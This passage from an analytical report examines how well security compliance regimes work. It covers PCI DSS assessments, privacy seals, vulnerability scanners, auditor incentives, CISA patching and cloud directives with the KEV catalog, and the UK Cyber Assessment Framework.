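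The PCI Security Standards Council similarly says in *Council CTO on Verizon's 2018 Payment Security Report* that its standards help prevent breaches "when implemented and maintained properly". That may well be true, but a breach can never be evidence against the standard if every breach is taken as proof of improper maintenance.

### What the claim is worth as evidence

Even if the verdicts were all fair, the industry's claim that every breached firm was non-compliant would mean little without knowing how many unbreached firms were compliant. Suppose compliance gave no protection and 14.3% of all firms were fully compliant, as in Verizon's 2023 data. The chance that ten breached firms would all be found non-compliant is then 0.857¹⁰, or about 21%, so the industry's unbroken record would be unremarkable.

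The rate in 2016 was 55.4%, and the same calculation gives 0.446¹⁰, or about 0.03%. This is strong evidence that compliance protects firms, but only if an interim assessor and a forensic investigator apply the same test. If the investigator's closer inspection would fail nine out of ten firms that the assessor passed, the true rate of full compliance would be 5.5%, and the chance of finding no compliant firm among the ten would rise to 57%.

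Verizon's 2017 report also found that breached organisations had lower compliance with ten of the twelve requirements. This is more useful than the claim that none was fully compliant, because it measures how far firms fell short instead of treating one lapse as total failure. The comparison could still be skewed if investigators examined the breached firms more closely. Verizon also sells compliance assessments, though that does not make its figures wrong.

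A fair test of the standard would compare breached firms with similar firms that had not been breached. Investigators could reconstruct each breached firm's systems as they stood the day before the intrusion and examine the other firms just as thoroughly. Reviewers would then grade both sets of records against the standard without knowing which firms had been breached. If the breached firms still scored worse, that would be evidence that complying with the standard helps prevent breaches.

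Part of the industry's argument is probably still right. Richey said that Visa often saw breaches that basic precautions, such as removing default passwords or limiting access to sensitive systems, would have prevented. If the theory about Target's default account is correct, Target's breach was one of these. It is reasonable to believe that firms that keep such controls working all year suffer fewer breaches, though the card industry's record of breached firms cannot prove it.

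But if that reply is right, Target's certificate was unreliable. If Target was already non-compliant in September, the assessor missed it, as banks later alleged in a lawsuit. If Target complied in September and lapsed by mid-November, the certificate was out of date within weeks. Either way, the banks that issued the 40 million cards could learn very little from it about the state of Target's network when the thieves broke in.

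## Who checks, who pays them, and what a certificate tells a buyer

A large merchant such as Target hires and pays its own PCI DSS assessor, and the banks that rely on the result have no say in that choice. An assessor who fails a client may lose next year's fee to a competitor, while one who passes a client too easily will probably face no consequences, because most firms with poor security avoid a serious breach in any given year.

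This conflict of interest matters even if every assessor is honest, because assessors make many judgements, such as which machines are in scope and whether a workaround is good enough. They also see only part of the network. *Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020) criticises PCI DSS for having assessors look for improperly stored card data on a sample of systems. Card numbers have a well-known format, so software could search every machine.

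Smaller merchants mostly assess themselves with a questionnaire. In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020) judged that an outside scanner could verify the answers to 31 of the 340 questions in the longest version. They found no direct legal penalty for answering falsely, although a card company may fine the merchant if a breach follows.

If assessors differ in strictness but issue certificates that look the same, firms with weak security have a reason to switch to the lenient ones, and the strict ones lose business. A buyer who sees only the certificate cannot tell whether a strict or a lenient assessor issued it.

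### Privacy seals and the websites that wanted them

Easy certification can also attract dishonest applicants. A dishonest website may gain more from a seal of approval than a well-known shop would, because customers already trust the shop. Economists call this adverse selection, and the usual example is insurance, which appeals most to people who expect to make a claim.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested this on two privacy seals, one from the company TRUSTe and one from BBBOnLine, part of the Better Business Bureau. The test rests on Bayes' rule, which gives the probability that a site with a seal is trustworthy:

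P(trustworthy | seal) = P(seal | trustworthy) × P(trustworthy) ÷ P(seal)

A seal should raise a buyer's confidence in a site only if trustworthy sites get seals more often than untrustworthy sites do.

Edelman compared lists of seal holders with SiteAdvisor's ratings for about half a million of the most visited websites. SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically, entered a fresh email address in each web form and counted the messages that arrived. It also used isolated virtual computers to install the programs a site offered and scan for spyware.

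| Group | Sites | Rated untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

About 0.38% of the untrustworthy sites had a TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.17% of the trustworthy ones. Most sites with the seal were still safe, but seeing it should have made a well-informed visitor slightly more suspicious.

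One possible explanation is that sites with forms and downloads are more likely both to seek a seal and to fail an automated test. When Edelman looked only at these sites, the link between the TRUSTe seal and untrustworthiness was weaker but still statistically significant. The better result for BBBOnLine is less certain. If its seal had made no difference, chance alone would have produced three or fewer bad sites out of 287 about 7% of the time. Among sites with forms or downloads, the estimate for BBBOnLine was also negative but not statistically significant.

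TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to change something first. Both claims could be true without contradicting Edelman, since an assessor can turn away some applicants and still attract a worse-than-average group.

A stronger objection is that SiteAdvisor tested for things that TRUSTe's rules did not forbid. TRUSTe set no limit on how much email a site could send or what software it could offer. One certified site's privacy policy allowed it to share users' addresses, and a single test address there received 485 messages a week. Some of the bad results therefore reflect TRUSTe's weak standard rather than poor checking. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

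But TRUSTe's checks were also weak. It relied mainly on what sites said about themselves and on user complaints. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 on and concluded that none required a member to change anything. It had revoked two certifications in ten years. Members paid up to $7,999 a year, and TRUSTe told users in its terms not to rely on the seal.

If customers knew all this, the seal would be worthless and no site would pay for it. Edelman suggests that many customers learn slowly, so a seal's later members exploit the reputation that its early members built. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. These figures assume that each site always behaved as it did when SiteAdvisor tested it.

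### Six scanners and a flawed shop

Rahaman and colleagues separated the check from the standard more clearly. Online merchants generally have to pass a quarterly scan, in which a company probes their website from outside for PCI DSS violations. The researchers built a working online shop with 35 deliberate flaws. A scanner could detect 29 of them from outside, and the card industry's rules required merchants to fix 26 of those.

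The researchers ordered scans from six companies under their test shop's name. Four of the companies were approved by the PCI Security Standards Council. After each scan, the researchers fixed only what the company demanded and then ordered another. All six companies eventually certified the shop while it still had serious flaws. The study does not name the companies, because some forbid customers to publish test results.

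| Scanner | Price | Flaws detected, out of 29 | Flaws left at certification | Left although detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (approved) | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 | 0 |
| 5 (approved) | $250 a year | 16 | 15 | 3 |
| 1 and 4 (approved) | $2,995 and $495 a year | 17 | 18 | 7 |
| 6 (not approved) | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 | 7 |
| 3 (not approved) | $67 a month | 7 | 25 | 4 |

Some of these failures are technical. None of the six found that an attacker could run database commands through the shop's login forms. This flaw is hard to detect from outside. The researchers tried four general website scanners, and only one found it, on one of the two login pages.

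Leniency explains other lapses. All six scanners detected that the shop's database was reachable from the internet, which should mean automatic failure under the Council's guidelines, but only two required a fix.

Price was a poor guide to strictness. Scanner 4 ran its scans on Scanner 1's equipment and gave the same results for a sixth of the price. A merchant who wanted an easy pass could have found one, especially since two of the companies offered free trials. Rahaman and colleagues did not observe any real merchant doing this, and six companies is a small sample given that the Council had approved 97.

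The researchers then tested 1,203 live websites that accept cards, using 17 checks gentle enough not to disrupt the sites. Of these, 1,031 (86%) had at least one violation that should have disqualified them from certification, and 43% had two or more. The researchers assumed that the sites had passed a scan, because banks require one, but did not confirm it.

The 86% also depends heavily on one flaw. About 63% of the sites loaded scripts from other companies without checking whether anyone had altered them. PCI DSS had no explicit rule about managing scripts on payment pages until version 4, so fewer sites would count as violators under a more lenient reading of the older standard. The violations are harder to dispute at the 14% of sites that could send sensitive information unencrypted and the 5% that exposed a database port to the internet.

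The Council told the researchers that it regularly warns or removes scanning companies based on feedback from their customers. That should catch scanners that raise false alarms, but it is much less likely to catch lenient ones, because a merchant who passes too easily has little reason to complain.

### What remains when a firm complies perfectly

Stevens and colleagues instead assumed that the check was perfect. They read three US standards line by line: the Internal Revenue Service's rules for protecting tax data, PCI DSS, and one of the electricity industry's rules for the power grid. They asked what could still go wrong at an organisation that followed every word. At least three researchers read each standard, and they discarded any problem they could not all agree on.

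| Standard | Controls | Problems found | Problems put to experts | Confirmed | Plausible | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax data (IRS) | 309 | 81 | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| Payment cards (PCI DSS) | 851 | 46 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Power grid (NERC) | 79 | 21 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |

They found 148 problems. The tax rules, for example, let technicians restore a system from a backup without checking whether the backup was infected too. PCI DSS set no deadline for fixing weaknesses found in a test attack. It also required assessors to make extra checks on automated wireless monitoring only if a firm had installed it, so a firm could avoid the risk of failing those checks by not installing it.

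Four experts reviewed only 49 of the problems, mostly ones the researchers considered most serious. A problem counted as confirmed if an expert had seen it in practice. Nearly all the confirmed problems concern tax data and payment cards. The grid expert confirmed only one of nine and pointed out that other grid rules, which the researchers had set aside, cover some of the gaps. Stevens and colleagues rank the grid standard as the strongest of the three, but relative to its length it had about as many problems as the tax rules, roughly one for every four controls.

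Their assumption that organisations follow the standards literally is realistic in at least one respect, because all four experts had seen auditors use the standards as checklists. But many organisations do more than the wording requires. New York City's security office, which supplied two of the experts, always encrypted complete tax records, although the rules did not require it to protect some of the names in them. *Above and Beyond*, a later study by Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues (2022), examined the measures that organisations add to fill such gaps.

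Only a change to the standard can fix such problems. The working group for the next version of PCI DSS adopted the researchers' advice on network segmentation. The IRS answered nine contact attempts over three months with only automated replies.

### The Pentagon's move to outside assessors

The US Defense Department used to let its contractors vouch for their own security. From the end of 2017, those handling sensitive but unclassified defence information had to meet 110 security requirements written by NIST. In 2019 the department's inspector general reported that contractors were not applying them consistently.

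The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which has three levels. Contractors with only basic contract information are at Level 1 and still assess themselves. Level 2 covers the 110 requirements. Many Level 2 contracts will require an outside assessment every three years, and a senior official at the contractor must affirm compliance in each year between. A firm that scores at least 88 out of 110 can pass conditionally if it has met certain essential requirements, but it must meet the rest within 180 days. Government staff assess contractors at Level 3, which is for the most sensitive work.

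CMMC requirements began to appear in contracts on 10 November 2025, and at first most called for self-assessment. Under the published schedule, outside assessment becomes the norm for Level 2 on 10 November 2026, and the programme extends to all relevant contracts on 10 November 2028. At the end of 2026 it is therefore too early to say whether certified contractors suffer fewer intrusions.

Outside assessment stops contractors from grading their own work, but they still choose and pay the assessor. The programme limits this conflict of interest by barring assessors from certifying contractors they have recently advised, and by letting the department send its own team, whose findings override the certificate.

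### When one company prepares the evidence

A 2026 dispute involved a different intermediary, Delve, which sells software that helps companies collect evidence for audits. These include SOC 2 audits, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a service company's controls. In *Delve*, the anonymous writer Deepdelver (2026) accused the company in March of producing fake evidence and writing auditors' conclusions for them.

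Delve denies this. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* says that customers can choose their own auditor or one from Delve's network of independent firms. Delve later said that those firms, not Delve, issue the reports. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reported that Delve's founders called the posts a smear campaign built on fabricated claims and selective screenshots. It also reported that the start-up investor Y Combinator had removed Delve from its programme, which one founder described as "parting ways".

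The accusations are unproven. Part of the case rests on leaked reports. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* says these reports used identical language about how well one security procedure worked. Delve says such overlap is normal when clients adopt the same controls. That could explain the identical language, since auditors often use a stock phrase when a test finds nothing wrong. The auditors' working papers would be better evidence, because they should record what each auditor tested and when.

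No one disputes that an auditor who gets clients through a software company's network has a reason to please both the company and the client. This would be a conflict of interest even if every report were accurate.

### Changing who chooses the assessor and who pays

The most direct remedy is to stop firms from choosing their assessors, and the best evidence for it comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat in which some factories still chose and paid their own environmental auditors. Those auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while independent measurements showed that 59% did.

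For the other factories, the experiment assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate reports. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited polluted less.

The experiment introduced these changes together, so we can't tell from it how much each one contributed. Neither random assignment nor central payment seems likely to be enough on its own. If a central fund pays the assessor but the firm chooses which one to hire, assessors still have to please the firm to get work. If a regulator assigns the assessor but the firm negotiates the fee, or can buy consulting from the assessor's company, the firm can still reward a lenient result.

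Both remedies have drawbacks. An assessor picked at random may not know the firm's technology, and assessors who can't win clients by doing better work have less reason to improve. How well central payment works also depends on who controls the fund. A card company that paid PCI DSS assessors would want fewer fraudulent transactions, but it would also want to protect the reputation of a standard it helped write.

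The grid and tax regimes go further by using staff auditors. A regional grid body sends four to seven of its own employees to each assessment, and the IRS inspects agencies itself. This removes the commercial relationship between the auditor and the organization being audited, but nobody has compared the accuracy of these auditors with that of hired assessors.

### Checking the assessor

Re-audits leave the market in place but give assessors a reason not to pass clients that should fail. Suppose failing a client would cost an assessor $150,000 in future fees. If a regulator re-audits 5% of certificates and detects 80% of the undeserved ones, each undeserved pass has a 4% chance of being caught. Leniency is then unprofitable only if the penalty exceeds $150,000 ÷ 0.04, or $3.75 million. Losing its accreditation could easily cost a large assessor that much, but perhaps not a small one.

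Re-auditing a network is harder than remeasuring the smoke from a chimney, because the network may have changed since the first visit. A regulator can avoid this problem by testing assessors on a system whose flaws it already knows. The PCI Council tests scanning companies before it approves them, but they know they are being tested and can prepare. Rahaman and colleagues avoided this by posing as an ordinary customer, and their scans cost $1,198 in total. The Council could afford to do the same every month. The method works better for automated scans than for on-site assessments, which would require a convincing fake company with staff to interview.

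Legal liability would let people harmed by a bad certificate recover their losses from the firm that issued it. Edelman proposed holding seal providers liable if they failed to take reasonable care. At present, those people usually have no contract with the assessor, and certifiers often disclaim responsibility in their terms.

In March 2014, after the Target breach, Trustmark National Bank and Green Bank sued Target and Trustwave, the security company they said had assessed it. They alleged that Trustwave had scanned Target's network in September 2013, before the breach, and found no vulnerabilities, and that it had monitored the network around the clock. Trustwave's chief executive replied that the company had not monitored Target's network and that Target had not outsourced its data security to Trustwave. Both banks had withdrawn their claims by early April, so no court decided whether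 an assessor owes anything to the banks that rely on its work.

Liability is also a weaker deterrent than re-audit unless the damages are very large. It applies only after a breach, and the victim must then prove that the assessor was at fault. If 2% of certified firms suffer a serious breach in a year and victims win against the assessor in a fifth of those cases, the assessor's chance of paying damages is 0.4% per client per year. To outweigh the same $150,000 in fees, damages would have to exceed $37.5 million, which is more than many assessors could pay. Insurance would cover some of that, but the insurer would then want to know how carefully the assessor works. Liability might also lead assessors to add disclaimers to their reports or turn away the firms with the weakest security.

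## Narrow orders with deadlines: CISA directives and the list of exploited vulnerabilities

CISA's patching orders avoid some of the problems with hired assessors, because CISA writes the orders and scans agencies' internet-facing machines to see who followed them. Civilian agencies appear to have patched faster as a result. But most of them failed to meet a later CISA order on cloud settings, although it was just as specific and software could check compliance.

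### What makes a directive binding

The 2014 rewrite of FISMA lets the Secretary of Homeland Security issue binding operational directives to carry out policies and standards set by the White House budget office, OMB. The law also requires agencies to comply, as CISA explains in its 2026 patching directive, BOD 26-04. The directives do not cover national security systems or certain military and intelligence systems. They cover systems that a contractor runs for an agency, but BOD 26-04 binds the contractor itself only if its contract requires compliance.

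CISA grants no waivers. Under its 2021 order, BOD 22-01, an agency that could not install a patch in time had to isolate the machine or take it off the network. CISA also promised to report agencies' progress each year to the Secretary, the director of OMB and the National Cyber Director. The law requires agencies to obey the directives, but CISA can't force them to, and it had no penalty for agencies that missed a deadline.

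### From severity scores to evidence of attacks

CISA issued the first of the three patching orders, BOD 19-02, in April 2019. It covered "high" and "critical" flaws (CVSS scores of at least 7 out of 10) that CISA's scans found on internet-facing systems.

CVSS measures how severe a flaw could be, but not whether attackers use it. Many flaws with critical scores are so complex that only researchers in laboratories have exploited them. Attackers often combine several lesser flaws, using one to get into a system and another to gain more control of it. An agency that fixed flaws in order of score could therefore spend weeks on ones that no attacker was using before it reached those that attackers were exploiting.

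CISA based BOD 22-01 on its finding that attackers had used fewer than 4% of known vulnerabilities. Suppose a network has 5,000 flaws, attackers use 4% of those flaws, or 200, and the security team can fix 100 this month. If the team chose at random, it would fix about four of the 200. With a list of the flaws that attackers use, it could fix 100 of them.

To enter that list, known as the KEV catalog, a flaw needs an identifying number from the public register of vulnerabilities, reliable evidence that attackers have exploited it, and a clear remedy, such as a patch from the supplier. The evidence comes from security companies, researchers, other governments and CISA's own investigations. CISA leaves a flaw out if it doubts the evidence, and otherwise adds it within 24 hours of learning about the attacks.

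By default, agencies had two weeks to fix a listed flaw, or six months if its CVE number was assigned before 2021. CISA could shorten these deadlines in an emergency. BOD 22-01 did not replace the 2019 order, so for almost five years agencies had to follow both.

### Four questions and a table of deadlines

BOD 26-04 replaced both orders in June 2026. Deadlines now depend on whether the affected system is exposed to the internet, whether the flaw is listed in the KEV catalog, whether attackers can automate its exploitation, and how much control it gives them. The answers to these four questions can combine in 16 ways. The table condenses the decision tree in *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide from CERT/CC, a Carnegie Mellon University centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws.

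| | Partial control, not automatable | Partial control, automatable | Total control, not automatable | Total control, automatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the catalog, exposed to the internet | 14 days | 3 days | 3 days and a check | 3 days and a check |
| In the catalog, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and a check |
| Not in the catalog, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
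| Not in the catalog, not exposed | Next upgrade | 60 days | Next upgrade | 60 days |

The "check" is a forensic triage, a quick examination of the machine for signs that an intruder has already used the flaw. "Next upgrade" means the agency can wait until it next rebuilds the machine or gives it a major upgrade.

Two flaws described by ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026) show how the table works. One, CVE-2019-1068, lets an attacker run code on Microsoft's SQL Server database software. It is in the catalog, so only the first two rows can apply, and the first applies if the agency's database server faces the internet. Running code of the attacker's choice amounts to total control of the software. Both total-control columns in that row give three days and a check, so the agency doesn't need to know whether attackers can automate the attack.

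If the server is not exposed to the internet, the agency has three days if attackers can automate the attack and 14 days if they cannot. Because the deadline also depends on exposure, an agency can sometimes gain time by taking a machine off the internet.

The other flaw, CVE-2015-3246, is in libuser, a Linux component for managing user accounts. An attacker can use it only after getting onto the machine some other way, so it is hard to automate an attack from start to finish. If the machine is internal, the agency has 14 days under the second row, whether the attacker gains partial or total control.

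On a public web server, the same flaw could need fixing within three days if CISA rates its impact as total, because exposure is judged by the machine and not the flaw. An intruder who has broken into the server is well placed to use the flaw, which is a reason for the strict deadline even though outsiders cannot reach the flaw directly.

Both flaws have CVE numbers from before 2021, so BOD 22-01 would have given agencies six months by default to fix them. The new order gives agencies no more than 14 days for any flaw in the catalog. Neither earlier order set a deadline for flaws outside the catalog on internal machines, but the new one requires agencies to fix some of them within 60 days. The option to wait for the next upgrade therefore relaxes agencies' own patching policies more than it relaxes CISA's earlier requirements.

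CISA publishes the answers to three of the four questions for every numbered flaw, so an agency has to work out only whether its own machine is exposed. To do this, it needs an accurate inventory of its machines, because an agency that doesn't know a server is on the internet will give it the wrong deadline.

The forensic check is new. A patch fixes the flaw but does not remove an intruder who has already used it. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, CISA's guidance gives agencies two hours from a flaw's listing to decide whether the flaw requires the check. Within the first day they should copy evidence from the machine's memory, which is lost when the machine is switched off, and then install the patch. A report on what they found is due within 72 hours.

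### How ready agencies are

Agencies had 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to start meeting the new deadlines. Little public evidence shows how many can.

CISA bases its case that the deadlines are achievable mainly on one large agency. Only 1% of the vulnerabilities there needed fixing within three days, and 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. At that rate, an agency with 500,000 unpatched flaws across its machines would still have to fix 5,000 in three days. A handful of patches might fix them all, but somebody would have to test each patch and find every machine that needed it.

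Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalog at CISA, expects frequent three-day deadlines and is "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. The law firm Wiley, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". Wiley advises companies that may have to meet similar terms in government contracts, so its clients would prefer longer deadlines. Beardsley's doubts are more persuasive because he now works for a security company that could gain from stricter deadlines.

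Agencies have already had some practice. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website security flaws* that on Tuesday 27 October, agencies learned they had until Thursday to fix flaws that could let hackers take over government web servers without a password. The number of agencies that met that deadline would be a better guide to their readiness than any forecast.

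Even after December, the first compliance figures will need to be interpreted cautiously, because agencies report their patching through Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation, the federal monitoring programme, and GAO has recommended that CISA improve the programme's data quality.

Companies that sell cloud services to the government face a harsher penalty than agencies do. FedRAMP, which certifies those services, will revoke the certification of any provider still not following its corresponding rules after 7 March 2027. An agency that misses the same deadlines will have to explain why, but it can't lose its right to operate.

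### Whether the orders sped up patching

CISA's own figures from the catalog's first two years are encouraging. Civilian agencies fixed more than 12 million instances of listed flaws between November 2021 and 2023, counting a flaw once for each machine that had it. On average, they fixed listed flaws nine days faster than other flaws, and 36 days faster on internet-facing machines. According to The Record, CISA official Eric Goldstein said the attack surface, meaning the risk from listed flaws on internet-facing federal systems, shrank by 79% from fiscal 2022 to fiscal 2023, even though the catalog had grown.

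An agency might fix listed flaws faster even without an order. A flaw gets into the catalog because attackers are using it, and by then the supplier has usually issued a warning and journalists may be writing about it. Comparing listed and unlisted flaws therefore can't separate the effect of the order from the effect of this attention.

According to CISA, the share of listed flaws that stayed exposed for 45 days or more fell by 72% at federal agencies, but by only 31% at the state and local governments and infrastructure companies that used its scanning service. Those organisations could see the same catalog and news but had no duty to act, so the comparison helps to separate the effect of the order from the effect of the published information. For example, if both groups had started at 40%, the share would have fallen to about 11% at the agencies and 28% at the other organisations.

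The difference suggests that the order had an effect beyond publicity. It isn't proof, because federal agencies may have had more money for patching or started with more neglected machines that were easy to fix. CISA was also reporting on the success of its own programme.

Bitsight, which sells security ratings based on scans of organisations' networks, published a larger comparison in 2024. The typical flaw on CISA's list took 174 days to fix, compared with 621 for the typical unlisted flaw, according to Proteus-Cyber's *Organizations patch CISA KEV list bugs 35 times faster than others*. The "35" in that headline should be 3.5.

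Severity explains part of that gap. Dark Reading's *Does CISA's KEV Catalog Speed Up Remediation?* (2024) reports Bitsight's finding that organisations fixed listed critical flaws 2.6 times faster than unlisted ones, and listed high-severity flaws 1.8 times faster, but that listing made almost no difference for medium-severity flaws. All three ratios are below the overall 3.5, probably because the catalog contains proportionally more severe flaws, which organisations would hurry to fix anyway.

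Federal agencies fixed listed flaws 65% faster than other sectors. This comparison is more relevant to the order than the 3.5 figure, because companies can see the catalog too but don't have to meet its deadlines. It would be more convincing if Bitsight had shown that agencies were not equally ahead on unlisted flaws, since a lead only on listed flaws would probably be due to CISA rather than to good management in general.

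Still, only about 40% of listed flaws were fixed by CISA's deadline, and 174 days is a long time to leave a flaw unfixed when attackers are known to use it.

More recent figures are worse. Verizon's 2026 breach report, which CISA officials quoted when they launched the new directive, found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of listed vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to fix one completely rose to 43 days, presumably counting only those that organisations finished fixing. These figures show that the catalog achieves little where organisations don't have to follow it. They don't show that federal agencies slowed down, because they cover organisations in general.

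Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* draws on more than a billion repair records from 10,000 organisations and also finds a decline. The number of critical vulnerabilities rose 6.5-fold over four years, and the share still open after a week increased. Organisations may well have been falling behind even while fixing more flaws than ever.

Almost all these figures come from companies that sell something related to patching. Qualys sells software that finds and fixes vulnerabilities, and concludes that repair at human speed can no longer keep up. Its competitor Tenable praises BOD 26-04 for adopting the approach Tenable has long promoted. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) also overstates how strict the order is. It gives a three-day deadline for every listed flaw that lets attackers take total control, but the deadline is 14 days if the machine is not exposed and attackers cannot automate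 the attack. These companies have more reason to publish alarming results than reassuring ones, though that doesn't make their data wrong.

VulnCheck, a company that sells information about exploited flaws, keeps a list more than two and a half times as long as CISA's. Researchers could test the effect of CISA's listing more fairly by comparing how quickly organizations patch flaws on both lists and flaws only on VulnCheck's. Attackers have used all of them, so the attacks would be less likely to explain a difference in patching speed. Researchers could also check whether patching speeds up on the day CISA lists a flaw or earlier, when news of the attacks comes out.

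### From faster patching to fewer breaches

Even if the orders sped up patching, agencies may not have suffered fewer breaches. CISA's figures count open flaws, not intrusions. Attackers who find one flaw patched may use another, or log in with a stolen password, as the intruder at the Office of Personnel Management did. Kevin Greene of BeyondTrust told SecurityWeek that the 2026 order doesn't address the excessive access rights that let an intruder move through a network. The criticism is sound, though BeyondTrust sells tools for controlling powerful accounts.

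The catalog also has a built-in delay. A flaw cannot enter it until attackers have used it on somebody, so no patching deadline can protect the first victims. When CISA issued BOD 22-01, it reported that attackers had used 42% of exploited flaws on the day they became public, and half within two days. Qualys tracked 52 prominent flaws and found that attackers had exploited half before their public disclosure.

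The delay affects later victims too. VulnCheck says its list identifies exploited flaws an average of 27 days sooner than CISA's. Suppose that once attacks begin, attackers have a 1% chance each day of breaking into a machine with an unpatched flaw, and the agency patches the flaw on the last permitted day. The chance of a break-in before the patch is 1 − 0.99ᵈ, where d is the number of days from the first attacks to the patch.

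| | 14-day deadline | 3-day deadline |
|---|---|---|
| CISA lists the flaw when attacks begin | 13% | 3% |
| CISA lists the flaw 27 days later | 34% | 26% |

The shorter deadline removes more than three-quarters of the risk if CISA lists the flaw at once, but less than a quarter if CISA lists it 27 days late. The 1% is invented, and the 27 days is a vendor's claim about its own product, but the calculation shows that finding out about attacks sooner could reduce risk more than cutting a few more days from the deadline.

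BOD 26-04 partly addresses this problem. It now requires exposed machines to be patched within three days if attackers could automate an attack and gain total control, even if nobody has yet seen them do it. The forensic check should catch some intruders who arrived before the patch. Neither measure helps against a flaw known only to attackers, and Wiley points out that the guidance does not cover flaws that have no patch.

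A 2026 breach at the FBI illustrates both the delay in patching and the harm that unpatched software can cause. In June, Google warned that hackers linked to the group ShinyHunters were attacking organisations that used PeopleSoft, Oracle's human resources software. Oracle disclosed a flaw and offered fixes the same day, apparently too late for the campaign's first victims. ShinyHunters later said it had used PeopleSoft to break into the FBI's job site, according to *Exclusive-Accenture contractor removed from FBI following damaging data breach, sources say* (Winter and Satter, 2026). The stolen data included medical records and descriptions of named employees' counterintelligence work.

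The FBI blamed a contractor who had failed to install a patch, and removed that person. If the missing patch was the one from June, the contractor had about three months to install it, so even a 60-day deadline would have been enough if enforced.

### The cloud order that most agencies missed

In December 2024 CISA issued BOD 25-01, which told agencies to adopt its secure settings for Microsoft 365 and other widely used cloud services (Federal News Network, 2024). The settings block outdated login methods and require two-step login, among other things. CISA also supplied software that checks whether an agency has applied them. Agencies had until June 2025 to apply the settings.

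The order had much of what seems to have made the patching orders work. It named specific actions, set a deadline and didn't depend on an assessor's judgement. Yet the DHS inspector general found in September 2026 that 88 of 102 civilian agencies had missed the deadline. In February 2026, eight months after it passed, 78 had still not applied all the mandatory settings (Starks, 2026, *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders*). If agencies continued to comply at that rate, a net ten every eight months, the last would do so in about 2031.

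The count may make agencies look further behind than they are, because an agency that missed one setting counts the same as one that ignored the order. If there were 50 mandatory settings and each agency had a 97% chance of applying any one of them, only 22% of agencies would have applied them all, which is close to the 24% that had done so by February. Patching would also look worse if measured this way, since few organisations can have fixed every listed flaw on time. Still, some agencies had not enforced two-step login, which is a serious gap however many other settings they had applied.

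The inspector general correctly concluded that CISA "lacks the authority necessary" to make agencies carry out its directives fully and on time. This could help explain why so many agencies fell short of both kinds of order. It can't explain why they patched faster than they applied cloud settings, because CISA had no more power to punish a late patch than a missing setting.

The size of the task probably explains some of the difference. A patch comes ready-made from the supplier and usually changes one product. Blocking an old login method can cut off older software that supports no other, and every employee has to set up two-step login. BOD 25-01 was specific but not narrow, because it demanded many changes at once rather than one checkable action by a date. But agencies had six months to make the changes, compared with two weeks for most patches, and most agencies still hadn't finished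 after fourteen months.

Staffing may also have mattered, and a penalty would not have fixed a shortage of engineers. Many federal agencies lost workers in 2025, while they were supposed to be changing their settings. CISA lost roughly a third of its own staff, which left it with fewer people to help agencies or follow up with those that were late.

The inspector general's data could help decide between these explanations if they show which settings each agency missed. If the agencies that finished last had the most old software or the fewest technical staff, they needed more time and people. If well-staffed agencies left a few easy settings undone for months, the likelier reason is that they faced no consequences for the delay.

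Formal powers may not be the only way to get agencies to comply. Agencies rapidly expanded their use of smart cards after the Office of Personnel Management breach. They faced no new fines, but they had to explain a very public breach, and the order came from the White House.

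## Assessing outcomes instead of controls: the UK Cyber Assessment Framework

CISA's directives set specific actions and deadlines for agencies. The UK's Cyber Assessment Framework (CAF) instead describes what a well-protected organisation can do, lets the organisation decide how to do it, and relies on a skilled assessor to judge whether it succeeds. The UK government has graded its own critical systems this way since 2023. Ministers learned much more about how weak those systems were from the grades, but repairs have been slow.

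### Objectives, outcomes and indicators

Version 4.0 of the CAF has four objectives: managing security risk, protecting against attack, detecting security events, and limiting the damage from incidents. These divide into 14 principles, such as asset management, and the principles divide into 41 contributing outcomes.

Each outcome has a table of "indicators of good practice", short statements describing an organisation that has achieved the outcome, one that has not and, for some outcomes, one that has partly achieved it. An organisation normally needs to meet every indicator in the "achieved" column to earn that grade, and matching a single indicator in the "not achieved" column normally means it has not achieved the outcome. A partial grade has to reflect real security benefits, and the NCSC warns against giving credit for "doing something vaguely relevant".

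An outcome here is a capability, such as knowing which machines a service depends on or noticing when staff break a security rule, rather than a count of breaches or losses. An organisation could therefore suffer a breach soon after achieving all 41 outcomes, or go a year without one despite achieving none. NCSC treats reliance on a clean record as a sign of failure, and one of its "not achieved" indicators is "Assurance is assumed because there have been no known problems to date." This is sensible because serious breaches are so rare that a clean record is weak evidence of good security.

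### Grading one outcome

Outcome B1.b concerns whether an organisation has put its security policies into practice and can demonstrate the benefits. The table summarises most of its indicators.

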